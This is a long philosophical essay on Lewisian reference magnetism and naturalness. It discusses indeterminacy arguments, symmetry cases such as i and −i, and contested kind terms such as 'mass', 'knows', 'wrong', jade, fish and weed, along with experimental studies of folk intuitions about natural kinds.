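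Published comments by Timothy Bays and John Hawthorne accompanied Williams's paper. Weatherson rejects the reading of Lewis on which Williams's argument depends, but notes that neither comment criticises it. Hawthorne's comments raised further difficulties for Lewis. Williams reports that they included more limited arguments for indeterminacy, one of which threatens the meanings of words in the actual world. Sud lists Hawthorne's article, *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007), among the serious objections to reference magnetism.

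### Do numbers have a degree of naturalness?

Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, rejects the third premise, that the complexity of the numerical interpretation has a fixed ceiling. He agrees that the interpretation fits the accepted sentences whatever the microphysics is, but points out that this does not make its naturalness independent of the microphysics. For Lewis, a meaning has a degree of naturalness only if a chain of definitions connects it to perfectly natural properties. If no such chain connects numbers to physics, the numerical interpretation has no degree of naturalness and cannot compete with other interpretations.

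Someone might answer that certain mathematical properties are perfectly natural too. Drobňák replies that we then have no way to compare the two interpretations. Suppose it takes 2,000 connectives to define the numerical one in mathematical terms and 2,500 to define the ordinary one in microphysical terms. Calling the numerical one more natural would be like ranking two high jumpers by the unconverted numbers when one result is in centimetres and the other in inches. He therefore requires all the candidates to be defined in the same fundamental terms.

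If those terms come from physics, Drobňák expects the ordinary interpretation to win. A number would most likely be defined in physical terms by its role in a larger theory that also mentions physical things. The full definition would then include definitions of all those physical things, making it several times longer than a typical direct definition. Every meaning in the numerical interpretation would need such a definition, but only some ordinary meanings would.

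Drobňák is right that Williams needs an extra assumption. Williams acknowledges in a footnote that mathematical vocabulary must have a finite definition in perfectly natural terms that is the same in every world. The comparison with centimetres and inches is less convincing. Lewis's canonical language is a single language with a predicate for every perfectly natural property. If some of these properties are mathematical, both interpretations have definitions in that language, and a connective counts the same in either definition.

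A more serious problem is that the construction doesn't need numbers. Suppose the lowest level of a deep world includes a row of n particles. Only the particle at one end has a certain perfectly natural property, and a perfectly natural relation connects each particle to the next. We can then define any particle in the row by its number of steps from that end. These definitions are purely physical, and they stay the same length however many layers lie between the row and the quarks. An interpretation about the row therefore has a fixed ceiling on the length of its definitions and still meets Drobňák's requirement. In a deep enough world it would beat the ordinary interpretation, and "dog" would apply to some of the particles in the row, which is no less absurd than having it apply to numbers.

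Counting some biological properties as perfectly natural would also block the argument, because extra layers of microphysics would then not lengthen the definition of "dog". Williams finds it embarrassing for a problem about meaning to force such a large change in metaphysics. Weatherson's reply requires a smaller change, which is to give up the idea that fit consists in making accepted sentences true. Many of Lewis's readers doubt he held that idea.

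### Symmetry and the square roots of −1

Ties can arise even in a shallow world if it is symmetrical. Suppose a permutation φ preserves every perfectly natural property and relation, so that x has such a property exactly when φ(x) does, and x stands in such a relation to y exactly when φ(x) stands in it to φ(y). Definitions in the canonical language combine these properties and relations using logical words, and we can prove by induction on the length of formulas that no such combination is true of x but false of φ(x). So if a predicate applies to the members of a definable set F, the permuted predicate applies to the members of φ(F), which is the same set.

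The argument about n + 1 symbols then fails, because the original definition with n symbols picks out exactly the same things as the longer one that mentions φ. Only names change reference. Length of definition cannot favour one referent of a name over the other, because every formula true of a is also true of φ(a), so no formula defines either of them.

Williams cites an example that Robert Brandom discussed in 1996. The complex numbers have the form a + bi, where a and b are ordinary real numbers and i is a square root of −1. But −1 has another square root, −i. Complex conjugation is the permutation that exchanges them, sending each number a + bi to a − bi. It leaves every real number where it was, and it preserves addition and multiplication. For multiplication, the product of a + bi and c + di is

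(ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i,

and the product of a − bi and c − di is

(ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i,

which is the conjugate of the first product. The table compares the two interpretations.

| | Standard interpretation | Conjugate interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "i" refers to | i | −i |
| "2 + 3i" refers to | 2 + 3i | 2 − 3i |
| "i × i = −1" | true | true |
| "(2 + 3i) × (1 + i) = −1 + 5i" | true | true |
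| "i × i = 1" | false | false |

Most exchanges of numbers are not symmetries. If "1" and "−1" exchanged referents, for example, "1 × 1 = 1" would become false, because −1 times itself is 1. Textbooks draw i above the line of real numbers and −i below it, but the drawing only records which of the two the author has decided to call "i". (Researchers who look for a representation of truth inside a trained model without labelled examples face a similar tie between "true" and "false".)

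Identifying complex numbers with pairs of real numbers breaks the symmetry between i and −i, because i is then the pair (0, 1) and −i is the pair (0, −1). The definition of (0, 1) may well be shorter, but that would settle which number "i" refers to only for someone who had already chosen this construction. Mathematicians also construct the complex numbers in other ways, and nothing in their use of "i" shows that they were referring to a pair.

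### A duplicated universe

A physical example comes from P. F. Strawson's 1959 book *Individuals*. Suppose the universe has two halves that are exactly alike, each with its own Earth, Taj Mahal and boy called Billy. Let φ exchange each thing with its twin. Under the permuted interpretation, "Billy" refers to the other boy, but "runs" still applies to the same things because both boys run. No description in purely general terms, however detailed, fits one boy but not the other.

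This creates much less indeterminacy than the ordinary permutation argument, because the universe with two halves may have only one symmetry besides the one that leaves everything in place. The referents of the names must also switch halves together. If "Billy" referred to a boy in one half while "the Taj Mahal" referred to the building in the other, "Billy is on the same planet as the Taj Mahal" would be false. In a universe that repeated the same pattern forever, each shift from one repetition to another would give a further interpretation.

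One response is to accept that reference is indeterminate in such cases. Williams suggests that we might be happy with this in abstruse parts of mathematics. For "i" this seems right, since every statement in the theory of complex numbers has the same truth value on both interpretations. But each interpretation must be uniform, giving every "i" the same referent. If the first "i" in "i × i = −1" referred to i and the second to −i, the product would be 1 and the equation would be false. *The price of inscrutability* (Williams 2008) begins with John Campbell's remark that reasoning depends on signs not arbitrarily changing their meaning from moment to moment. Someone who accepts the indeterminacy must therefore exclude mixed interpretations and count as true whatever is true on both uniform ones.

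Accepting the indeterminacy is less attractive for "Billy", because the boy's mother would be referring no more to her son than to a child in a part of the universe she has never visited. Williams notes that we can be confident our universe isn't symmetrical in this way, so perhaps it doesn't matter what would happen if it were. But then whether her words refer determinately depends on cosmology. If astronomers discovered an exact duplicate of our region far away, they would also discover that she had never determinately referred to her son. It is more plausible that "Billy" refers to him whatever the rest of the universe is like.

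Causation could break the tie between the boys. Each has caused people in his own half to use the name "Billy", so the pattern of causes is symmetrical. But the question is what this particular woman's word refers to, and only one of the boys has caused her to use it. Lewis didn't want a separate causal constraint, but Williams describes a way to get a similar result from naturalness:

1. The naturalness of an interpretation depends on the meanings of all its words, including words such as "I".
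2. The meaning of "I" is a rule that takes any situation in which someone speaks and gives the speaker.
3. The permuted rule gives the speaker's twin, so its definition is longer.
4. So the interpretation on which "I" refers to the speaker is more natural.

Once "I" refers to the speaker, ordinary fit can settle what "Billy" refers to. The mother accepts "I have met Billy", which is false if "Billy" refers to the twin. The same approach should work for "that boy" if the rule for "that" picks out whatever the speaker is pointing at. This is a good answer to the duplicated universe, and Williams believes it extends to Hawthorne's cases. It relies on measuring the naturalness of rules as well as properties, so someone who applies naturalness only to predicates cannot use it.

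As Williams acknowledges, this does not help with i and −i. Nobody has encountered either number or can point to it, and neither causes anything. If a mathematician tries to specify one as "the root I have in mind", some further fact must make her thought be about i rather than −i. Because the two are symmetric, there is no such fact for naturalness to favour.

Another option for mathematics is to deny that "i" is a name. In a proof, a mathematician who knows that −1 has square roots may write "let i be one of them". The letter is then a parameter, which stands for either root without naming one. The proof is valid because it uses only facts that hold of both. On this view there is no tie to break, since "i" was never meant to refer to a particular root. The drawback is that mathematicians normally drop a parameter at the end of a proof, whereas they have used "i" for centuries as if it were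 a name like "7". Even so, the view describes how they introduce the letter better than the claim that it refers to one root through some unknown fact. The view is not plausible for "Billy", because the boy's mother had a particular child in mind when she named him.

### Ties without symmetry

Sud's two results about logical words rest on ties that don't require any symmetry in the world. The first proof assumes that there is a proposition that our language cannot express, even with variables. This is plausible, since a language without "knows" and related vocabulary presumably cannot express the proposition that someone knows that grass is green, and a richer language than ours could presumably express things that ours cannot.

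Let p be such a proposition, and let F be the property that a thing has in any possible situation exactly when p is true there. No predicate of the language can express F, because applying that predicate to something would express p. Sud treats the meaning of "something" as a rule that takes a property and gives the proposition that something has it. He changes the rule only for F, so that it gives the proposition that monkeys fly. No sentence combines "something" with a predicate for F, so every sentence keeps its truth conditions. Names and predicates also keep their usual meanings, so the altered interpretation ties with the standard one if only predicates count towards naturalness.

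Someone might reply that this is harmless because the meaning of a logical word consists only in the inferences it allows, and these are the same on both interpretations. Sud thinks it ad hoc to say this about logical words but not about predicates. His second proof avoids the reply by changing the meaning of a predicate as well. It takes a word that applies to nothing in any possible situation, such as "unicorn" on some philosophers' view, and reinterprets it as standing for a perfectly natural property that nothing in the actual world has. Changes to the meanings of the logical words then restore the truth conditions of every sentence. If the original meaning of "unicorn" was less than perfectly natural, the altered interpretation beats the original one.

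## Cases in which speakers are said to be mistaken about their own words

The proofs concern interpretations that everyone already rejects, such as one on which "dog" refers to numbers. Philosophers also use particular words to argue about magnetism, asking whether everyone who uses a word could be wrong about what it applies to.

On a theory that equates meaning with use, a word applies to exactly the things its speakers apply it to. Such a theory can still allow for one person's mistakes by counting only what speakers would say if they knew the relevant facts. Someone who calls a wax apple a fruit, for example, would take the word back after biting it. But the theory cannot allow for an error that everyone shares and that persists when they know all the facts about the case, because it has no other standard by which their verdict could be wrong. Weatherson (2003) objects in *What Good are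 Counterexamples?* that on such a theory people could not be mistaken about what counts as knowledge.

He thinks there have been errors of this kind. People once said that the sun was not a star, because they thought the important similarity among stars was being visible in the night sky. But most of the things they called stars share a more important property, which the sun also has. If "star" already referred to that more natural property, then what they said about the sun was false, even if it fit their use of the word. To correct the mistake, they only needed to learn more about the other stars, not about the sun.

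The same idea helps to distinguish disputes about facts from disputes about words. In an example Weatherson borrows from Robert Cummins, if a child says it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys, we suspect his politics, but if he says it is fair that dreams are purple, we suspect he means something else by "fair". On Weatherson's account, people mean the same thing by a word if the same property best balances fit and naturalness for each of them. Highly natural properties are rare, so a person's use has to differ a great deal before another property becomes the best candidate.

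### "Mass" before relativity

Newtonian physicists held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass is the same for every observer. According to relativity, no quantity satisfies both claims. If a body has rest mass m and speed v, and c is the speed of light, its momentum is

p = γmv, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

Relativistic mass, γm, makes it true that momentum is mass times velocity, but its value differs between observers in relative motion. Rest mass is the same for all observers, but using it makes the claim about momentum false for anything that moves. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the sun, the two differ by only about five parts in a billion, so nothing in Newtonian practice required physicists to choose between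 them.

Either interpretation therefore makes the physicists wrong about something central. Field judged that their use favoured neither, and if he was right, a tie-breaker is enough to give "mass" a determinate meaning. Williams, who is sympathetic to magnetism, expects the tie-breaker to favour rest mass, which physicists now find more interesting because it doesn't depend on a frame of reference. But Weatherson, who is also sympathetic to magnetism, thinks the two quantities are about equally natural, and that the question of what the word meant probably has no answer.

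Comparing the lengths of definitions does not obviously settle whether rest mass or relativistic mass is more natural. Someone who starts with rest mass can define relativistic mass by multiplying by γ, and someone who starts with relativistic mass E and momentum p can define rest mass as √(E² − p²), in units where c is 1. Rest mass is probably more natural because a body's relativistic mass depends on the reference frame, but this judgement is based on physics rather than on length of definition.

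The verdict that Newton was talking about rest mass may also partly reflect hindsight. Physicists today use "mass" on its own for rest mass, so anyone who now reports that Newton wrote about mass describes him as writing about rest mass. If physicists had kept the word for relativistic mass, the same report would describe him as writing about relativistic mass. Williams adds that a causal theory could also favour rest mass, if rest mass alone has the right causal connections to the word. The case therefore illustrates a tie-breaker well, but it is weak evidence that naturalness breaks the tie.

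### "Knowledge" and justified true belief

According to a simple theory, knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples, and others soon added more. In one, based on a case of Roderick Chisholm's, a woman looks across a field, sees a dog that looks exactly like a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind a hill. Her belief is justified and true, yet most philosophers judge that it isn't knowledge.

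A narrower meaning for "knows" therefore fits use better. Weatherson suggests that the simple theory might be correct anyway. He would judge a theory of knowledge by how few of our judgements about cases it contradicts, whether its general consequences are acceptable, whether it explains knowledge in theoretically important terms, and how simple it is. The simple theory does badly on the first test, but he thinks it may do better than its rivals on the others. Because the narrower meanings fit use better, this argument requires naturalness to be weighed against use, not just used to break ties.

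Weatherson gives the weaker of these judgements less weight against the simple theory. In another well-known case, Henry looks at a real barn in an area full of fake ones and correctly believes that it is a barn. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* notes that people disagree about whether Henry knows this, so implying that he does counts less against a theory than contradicting the verdict about the sheep.

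One objection is that persuading people to say that the woman knows would only change what "knows" means. Weatherson replies that there are no reasonably natural relations close to our present use, so even a large change in use might not change which relation is the best candidate. His evidence is that philosophers have proposed analyses of knowledge for decades without finding one that works. But we would also expect them to fail if "knows" stood for something quite unnatural, as he thinks "blue" does.

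His reply draws on a set of claims that many people find plausible:

1. Two people with the same evidence know the same things.
2. We know many things about the world around us.
3. Some victims of massive deception, who have few true beliefs about their surroundings, have the same evidence as we do.
4. Whatever anyone knows is true.

These claims cannot all be true. If "knows" stands for a fairly natural relation, that relation can determine which claim is false. If it doesn't, Weatherson thinks there may be no answer, and people who argue about scepticism may each be right in their own sense of the word. He considers this a serious drawback, though someone who doubts magnetism could accept it.

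Another objection, which Peter Klein suggested to Weatherson, is that justified true belief may not be natural either. Some beliefs are justified, in a sense, because they are true, while for others it is a coincidence that they are both justified and true, so a property that covers both kinds may be a mere disjunction of two unrelated properties. Weatherson finds this argument compelling at first sight, and notes that it would show that joining two natural properties with "and" can produce an unnatural one. That is hard to reconcile with measuring naturalness by length of definition, since the definition of justified true belief is only slightly longer than the definitions of its parts. Weatherson thinks it would also conflict with two of Lewis's accounts of naturalness, on which natural properties correspond to universals or make their bearers resemble one another. If Klein is right, Weatherson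 says, we have to fall back on the account that takes naturalness as primitive. A magnetist could then no longer appeal to length or resemblance to show which meaning of "knows" is more natural.

Lewis apparently did not think simplicity could rescue the theory. Weinberg notes in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* that Lewis named Gettier and Gödel as the two people who may have conclusively refuted a philosophical theory. Weatherson claims only that it is possible, though perhaps not likely, that the simple theory is true.

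### Moral words

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, in which two communities give moral words the same role in their lives but apply them to different acts. Williams, in *Normative Reference Magnets*, describes a version set in Utilitas and Kantopia. In both places, people blame anyone who they think has acted wrongly without an excuse. People in Utilitas call an act wrong if it fails to produce as much happiness as possible, while people in Kantopia call an act wrong if the agent could not will that everyone act that way. The two communities give opposite answers when asked whether it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save many, and many philosophers judge that they are disagreeing about the same subject.

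If so, "wrong" refers to the same property in both communities, although their uses of the word favour different properties. At least one community is then making a large and systematic error. Naturalness could not produce this result if it only broke ties, because in each community one candidate fits use much better than the other. It has to be weighed against fit with use, and the shared property has to be natural enough to outweigh most of a community's moral theory.

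Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson argued in 2016 that magnetism can explain the case. Wrongness is unlikely to have a short definition in terms of particles, so they gave up Lewis's restriction to physics and counted the basic properties of any serious science, including moral theory, as perfectly natural. On this account, if the Kantians are right about morality, the property that "wrong" stands for in Kantopia is far more natural than failing to maximise happiness, and people in Utilitas also refer to it with the word.

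Laura and François Schroeter had objected that if conventional morality, human flourishing and preference satisfaction are natural too, naturalness will not single out one of them. Dunaway and McPherson could reply that these properties are not basic to any serious science. But Williams needs only one natural rival. A community of egoists might call an act wrong if it fails to serve the agent's own interests. If self-interest is a basic property in economics or psychology, it is as natural as moral wrongness and fits the egoists' use much better, so their word refers to it. The egoists and the people of Kantopia are then talking about different things, although both use the word to blame people in just the same way. Williams regards this as a structural defect in the approach, because some community could always build its morality around a natural property from another science.

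Mark van Roojen proposed making naturalness relative to a discipline, so that moral properties are the magnets for people engaged in moral inquiry. The Schroeters replied that whether people are engaged in moral inquiry seems to depend on what they are thinking about, which is what a theory of reference is supposed to explain.

### Explaining moral agreement without magnets

Williams's own explanation relies on charity. He holds that the correct interpretation of a person makes her as responsive as possible to good reasons. Suppose Sally blames people when she judges that they have done something "W" without an excuse, and does not blame them when she judges that what they did was not W. The argument then runs as follows:

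1. Judging that an act is wrong and unexcused leads a reasonable person directly to blame the agent, and no other property has this effect unless having it entails being wrong.
2. Judging that an act is not wrong stops a reasonable person from blaming the agent, and judging that it lacks some other property does so only if every wrong act has that property.
3. So Sally's link between W and blame is most reasonable if W means wrongness.

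If the Kantians are right, the first premise excludes "fails to maximise happiness". The second premise excludes narrower properties, such as being deceitful for one's own benefit, because an act that lacks such a property might still be wrong. The conclusion holds even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian, since she can reasonably hold a false theory of what makes acts wrong.

This explanation counts the connection with blame as part of how people use the word. Use then favours the shared meaning, so naturalness does not have to outweigh it. Williams allows an exception for someone like Suzy, who blames people for acts that are W but also treats failing to maximise happiness as a reason, needing no further support, for calling an act W. No interpretation makes both habits reasonable, and he accepts that her word does not determinately mean wrongness. His premises can also be disputed, such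 as the assumption that moral reasons apply to people whatever their aims. If moral reasons apply only to people with a certain aim, the argument shows only that those people are talking about the same subject.

Williams can also accept the argument that charity makes "green" mean green rather than grue. But on his account this preference depends on how people use the word. Interpreting "grue" as standing for a property suitable for generalising would make someone who refuses to generalise with it seem less reasonable.

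Joshua Gert's alternative starts from what people do with words, generalising the expressivism of Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, on which calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it. On Gert's account, what "water" refers to can vary with the chemistry of the speakers' surroundings, and what "red" refers to can vary with how they are disposed to apply it, but what "immoral" refers to seems to vary with neither. An expressivist can explain this by saying that both communities use the word to condemn. Williams and Gert both use the word's role to explain why the communities share a subject, and neither needs wrongness to be more natural than the other properties the word could refer to.

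Others question whether the case is a problem. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the causal theory Horgan and Timmons originally attacked was never vulnerable to the case, because that theory includes an epistemic constraint on reference. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, discuss R. M. Hare's older example of a missionary and a group of cannibals who both use "good" as a term of praise but apply it to different people. They argue that people can genuinely disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. If they are right, the judgement that Utilitas and Kantopia disagree does not establish that the two refer to the same property.

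### Meaning as use minus pragmatics

Tim Sundell objects that magnetism makes room for systematic error only by attributing to ordinary speakers mistakes that the evidence about their language does not justify. He proposes instead that meaning is use minus pragmatics. Pragmatics covers what speakers convey beyond the literal meanings of their words, and their reasons for not saying things that are true but pointless.

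Weatherson uses the word "voluntary" as an example. Gilbert Ryle held that morally neutral acts, such as scratching one's head, are neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice's work suggests that people don't call these acts voluntary because there is usually no reason to say so, even though it would be true. Weatherson adds that "voluntary" then stands for a natural property that covers these acts too. But once we discount people's reluctance to say pointless things, their use of the word already supports this meaning, so we don't need to appeal to naturalness.

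In the sheep case, by contrast, people who know every detail and see the point of asking still deny that the woman knows. Unless their denial has a pragmatic explanation, Sundell's formula implies that "knows" does not mean justified true belief. Weatherson agrees that a mistaken intuition counts much less against a theory if we can explain why people have it, and says philosophers should have been looking for such an explanation of the Gettier judgements. Without one, Sundell's complaint about unjustified errors applies fully to this case.

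Sundell's view also has drawbacks. It implies that meanings vary a good deal between speakers and over time, and that many statements that seem mistaken are true. If people once consistently refused to call the sun a star, and pragmatics does not explain the refusal, they were right in their own language, and astronomers later changed the meaning of "star". Weatherson finds this implausible. Sundell replies that a realist can still judge between the two languages, because one that groups the sun with the stars may describe the world better even if speakers of both say only true things. On this view, natural properties help to determine which meanings are worth having rather than what words already mean.

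His objection applies to naturalness when it is weighed against fit with use. A tie-breaker never selects a meaning when a rival fits use better, so it adds no errors beyond those the best-fitting interpretations already involve. Someone could accept that meaning is use minus pragmatics and still appeal to naturalness to choose between the standard and permuted interpretations of "Billy runs", which match on every use.

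### Speakers as judges

People who judge these cases also use the words in question. Someone who denies that the woman knows there is a sheep is giving an opinion about knowledge, but is also adding to the use that helps determine what "knows" means. Both sides already accept that people talk this way. Asking more people would better measure how well an interpretation fits use, but it would not show whether naturalness can outweigh that fit.

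Judgements about reference and disagreement seem more relevant, but they have a similar weakness. Weatherson treats it as obvious that people who said the sun was not a star spoke falsely, and he counts this in favour of his theory of meaning. Yet the theory also allows him to set aside the equally firm judgement about the sheep. This is consistent because he thinks a theory may overrule some judgements if it respects most of them. But Sundell can use the same policy to keep the judgement about the sheep and give up the one about the sun.

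Cummins argued that we should not rely on intuitions at all because we cannot check them independently, whereas Galileo's contemporaries could test his telescope by pointing it at distant mountains and then going to look at them. Ernest Sosa replied that we have no independent check on perception as a whole either. Weatherson answered that sight and touch can at least check each other, but it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that could do the same.

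Intuitions about reference also differ between people. Andow's *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism* discusses an argument by Ron Mallon, Edouard Machery and colleagues, who cite studies that found such differences within and between cultures. They argue that anyone who relies on these intuitions will end up with referential pluralism, on which no single theory of reference is correct for everyone, and they regard that as absurd. Andow thinks that philosophers can rely on intuitions without accepting pluralism. Even if Andow is right, a philosopher's confidence that Newton meant rest mass, or that Utilitas and Kantopia share a subject, is limited evidence until we know how many other speakers agree.

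## Jade, fish and weed: words whose use does not follow natural kinds

A natural kind is a class whose members share an underlying nature, such as a chemical substance or a branch of the evolutionary tree. If naturalness can outweigh some mismatch with how people use a word, then a word they apply to roughly the members of a natural kind should refer to that kind. On Weatherson's account, "star" is such a word, since it referred to the sun even when people denied that the sun was a star. But jewellers sell two different minerals as jade, the animals now called fish do not make up a branch of the evolutionary tree, and no botanical discovery could show that the plants a gardener pulls up were never weeds.

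### Jade

The two minerals called jade are jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Both are tough, often green, and polish well. They are so difficult to tell apart that the archaeologist Barnes counts correct identification among the greatest problems in studying ancient jades.

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte used jade to argue that when scientists seem to discover what a kind term already meant, they are often changing its meaning. On his account, Chinese craftsmen had worked nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite arrived in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century. People noticed that the new stone was different but eventually accepted it as jade. They could have called it an imitation, and neither choice would have been a mistake, because it had been vague whether the word applied to such a stone.

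Ian Hacking corrected the history in 2007. In a passage included in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, he traces the European word to jadeite. In the sixteenth century, Spanish conquistadors learned of a stone, jadeite, that Mesoamericans wore to cure colic, and called it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin". According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, a misprint in a French translation turned this into *pierre le jade*. By the mid-seventeenth century the American supply had ended, and Europeans, who remembered the name but not the material, applied it to carvings arriving from China.

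The scientific name changed its reference in the same way. "Nephrite" comes from the Latin version of the Spanish phrase, so it also began as a name for the American stone. Hacking traces it to the Swedish mineralogist Axel von Cronstedt in 1758, while the museum credits the German geologist A. G. Werner in 1780. Both were naming what is now called nephrite, though Hacking thinks it only likely that mineralogists had samples by then. In 1863 the French chemist Augustin Damour analysed a Chinese jade, found that it was a different mineral, and named it jadeite.

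The European word for jade applied first to jadeite, then to nephrite, and then to both, so it does not fit LaPorte's story of a word for nephrite that speakers stretched to cover jadeite. The shift from jadeite to nephrite resembles cases in Koch and Wiegmann's *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*. In two experiments, ordinary speakers read stories in which people constantly apply a word such as "water" or "salt" to a different kind of stuff. Participants tended to judge that the word had switched to the new kind.

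The last stage is harder for magnetism. Jadeite and nephrite are each more natural than the property of being one or the other, since that property, as Lewis might say, adds a disjunction. If naturalness could outweigh much misfit with use, Damour would have discovered that half of what was sold as jade was not jade. Chemists did establish that iron pyrites, which prospectors sometimes took for gold, is not gold. But prospectors made that mistake only occasionally, whereas dealers and collectors had long applied "jade" to large amounts of both minerals.

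### Whales in court

New York State required merchants to pay to have fish oil inspected. In 1818 the merchant Samuel Judd refused to pay for three barrels of sperm whale oil, arguing that whales are not fish, and the inspector, James Maurice, took him to court. D. Graham Burnett, a historian who wrote a book about *Maurice v. Judd*, described the witnesses in an interview with Najafi (2008), *Cutting the World at Its Joints*. One whaleman, a captain proud of reading the encyclopedia, said that whales were obviously not fish, while another said that people in the industry had always talked of them as fish. Samuel Latham Mitchill, the city's leading naturalist, testified "that a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury quickly found for Maurice.

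Phillips's *Cetacean semantics* sets out, and then replies to, a dilemma that Mark Sainsbury saw in the case. If New Yorkers were wrong to say "Whales are fish", that conflicts with the idea that a community's use of a word determines its meaning. If they were right, because "fish" then had a wider meaning, we don't disagree with them when we say that whales are not fish, and it is hard to see what the two sides in court were arguing about.

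Phillips answers that they were arguing about the statute. The jury had instructions to consider how traders used "fish oil" and then how people in general used "fish". Traders never sold whale oil as fish oil, and one merchant said the two were as different as molasses and sugar, but in general use whales counted as fish. The jury had to decide which use the legislators had in mind. The legislators soon passed a clearer law exempting whale oil. Phillips compares *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), in which the US Supreme Court classed tomatoes as vegetables under a tariff law while accepting that they are botanically fruit.

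This explains how the parties could have a real dispute without meaning the same thing by "fish", but it doesn't settle whether an ordinary New Yorker who said "Whales are fish" spoke truly. In *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré says she did. On his view, whales were fish then but are not fish now, because educated speakers have stopped applying the word to them. He thinks they stopped for a bad reason, the belief that scientists had found out what fish are. Scientists can say what all mammals have in common because "mammal" came into English from science, but "fish" did not, and we could have taught children that whales are mammalian fish.

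A magnetist could answer that the earlier speakers were wrong, as people were about the sun. That answer requires "fish" to have a more natural meaning that excludes whales, and its modern meaning is a poor candidate. Dupré points out that some tuna are as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water, that one lungfish species gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills, and that sharks are only slightly more closely related to salmon than to lampreys. Evolutionary descent is a further problem, because salmon are more closely related to humans than to sharks, so any complete branch that includes salmon and sharks also includes humans.

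| Candidate meaning of "fish" | Starfish | Lamprey | Salmon | Whale | Human | Whole branch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal that lives only in water | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Modern everyday meaning | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Vertebrate with jaws, or descended from one | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Some biologists want to use "fish" for the branch in the last row. A letter in Inference objects that calling a whale a fish on these grounds will usually confuse people. If "fish" does mean that branch, Mitchill's testimony was still true, since a whale and a man are both fish. So if descent is the measure of naturalness, magnetism suggests, if anything, that New Yorkers were right to think whales are fish but wrong to think humans are not.

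William Whewell was content for whalemen and naturalists to use the word "fish" differently. John Stuart Mill agreed that whether whales are fish depends on our purpose, but Burnett says he also wanted the two usages to converge. Mill thought we should aim for the categories that someone would choose if they knew everything about the objects and had no special interest in any of their features. This ideal is close to Lewis's naturalness, but Mill offered it as a standard for improving language, much as Sundell does, and not as an account of what words already mean.

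### Weeds and other useful categories

A weed is roughly a wild plant growing where people don't want it. A dandelion can be a weed in a lawn and a salad leaf in a kitchen garden, and weeds belong to many unrelated plant families. If a botanist discovered that an admired flower poisons nearby crops, farmers might start treating it as a weed, but only because they want their crops to live. By contrast, a chemist can show that a ring is not gold even if its owner is happy with it.

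Burnett found in logbooks from the 1820s and 1830s that American whalers usually kept the word "whale" for species they could sell. A whaler might record "lots of finbacks and sulphur-bottoms, but no whales", although the sulphur-bottom is the blue whale. These animals were worth nothing to whalers because they were too big and fast to kill.

Categories that depend on human interests need not be arbitrary. In Dupré's example, cooks have good reason to group onions together, although biologists do not. Whether a plant is suitable for flavouring a stew is presumably an objective fact about it. Onions and weeds are certainly less miscellaneous than most sets of plants.

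Words like "weed" count against the idea that words tend to refer to the kinds recognised by science, but not against a weaker preference for less contrived meanings. Gardeners' past use of "weed" also fits "weed if examined before t, and otherwise rose", and something has to exclude that meaning, just as something has to exclude grue. A preference for less contrived meanings would exclude both.

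### Experiments on kind terms

Putnam's best-known case for that stronger idea is Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Most philosophers have agreed with him that the liquid is not water. He and Saul Kripke explained such judgments with a causal-historical theory, on which a kind term refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples to which people first applied it. They opposed description theories, on which a kind term refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it.

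Magnetism can support the same conclusion for a different reason. Before modern chemistry, people's use of "water" fit both H₂O and any liquid with the familiar look, taste and uses, because the samples they met were both. If H₂O is more natural, then "water" refers to it even if naturalness only breaks ties, and the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. Magnetism gives a definite answer here before anyone consults speakers, which it does not do for jade or fish.

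Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, tested whether speakers agree. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read about a substance or animal whose underlying nature differed from that of gold, tigers or water. It looked either just like the real thing or quite different. Participants then chose one of three statements: it was a member of the kind, it was not, or it was a member in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly one.

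| Case | Member in one sense, not in another | Member | Not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter gave the standard philosophical answer about water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The 92 who read about lookalikes leaned towards agreeing with both. Their ratings averaged 4.73 for the claim that the thing is a member in one sense and 4.39 for the claim that in another sense it is not.

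Context also mattered, much as it did in *Maurice v. Judd*. Another experiment asked 456 people the question under either a university's rule about materials for science exams or a town's rule, such as one about building pools of water. People were more willing to count the lookalike as a member of the kind under the town's rule. Tobia and colleagues found the same difference for genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. The effects were small, with context accounting for roughly 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in ratings.

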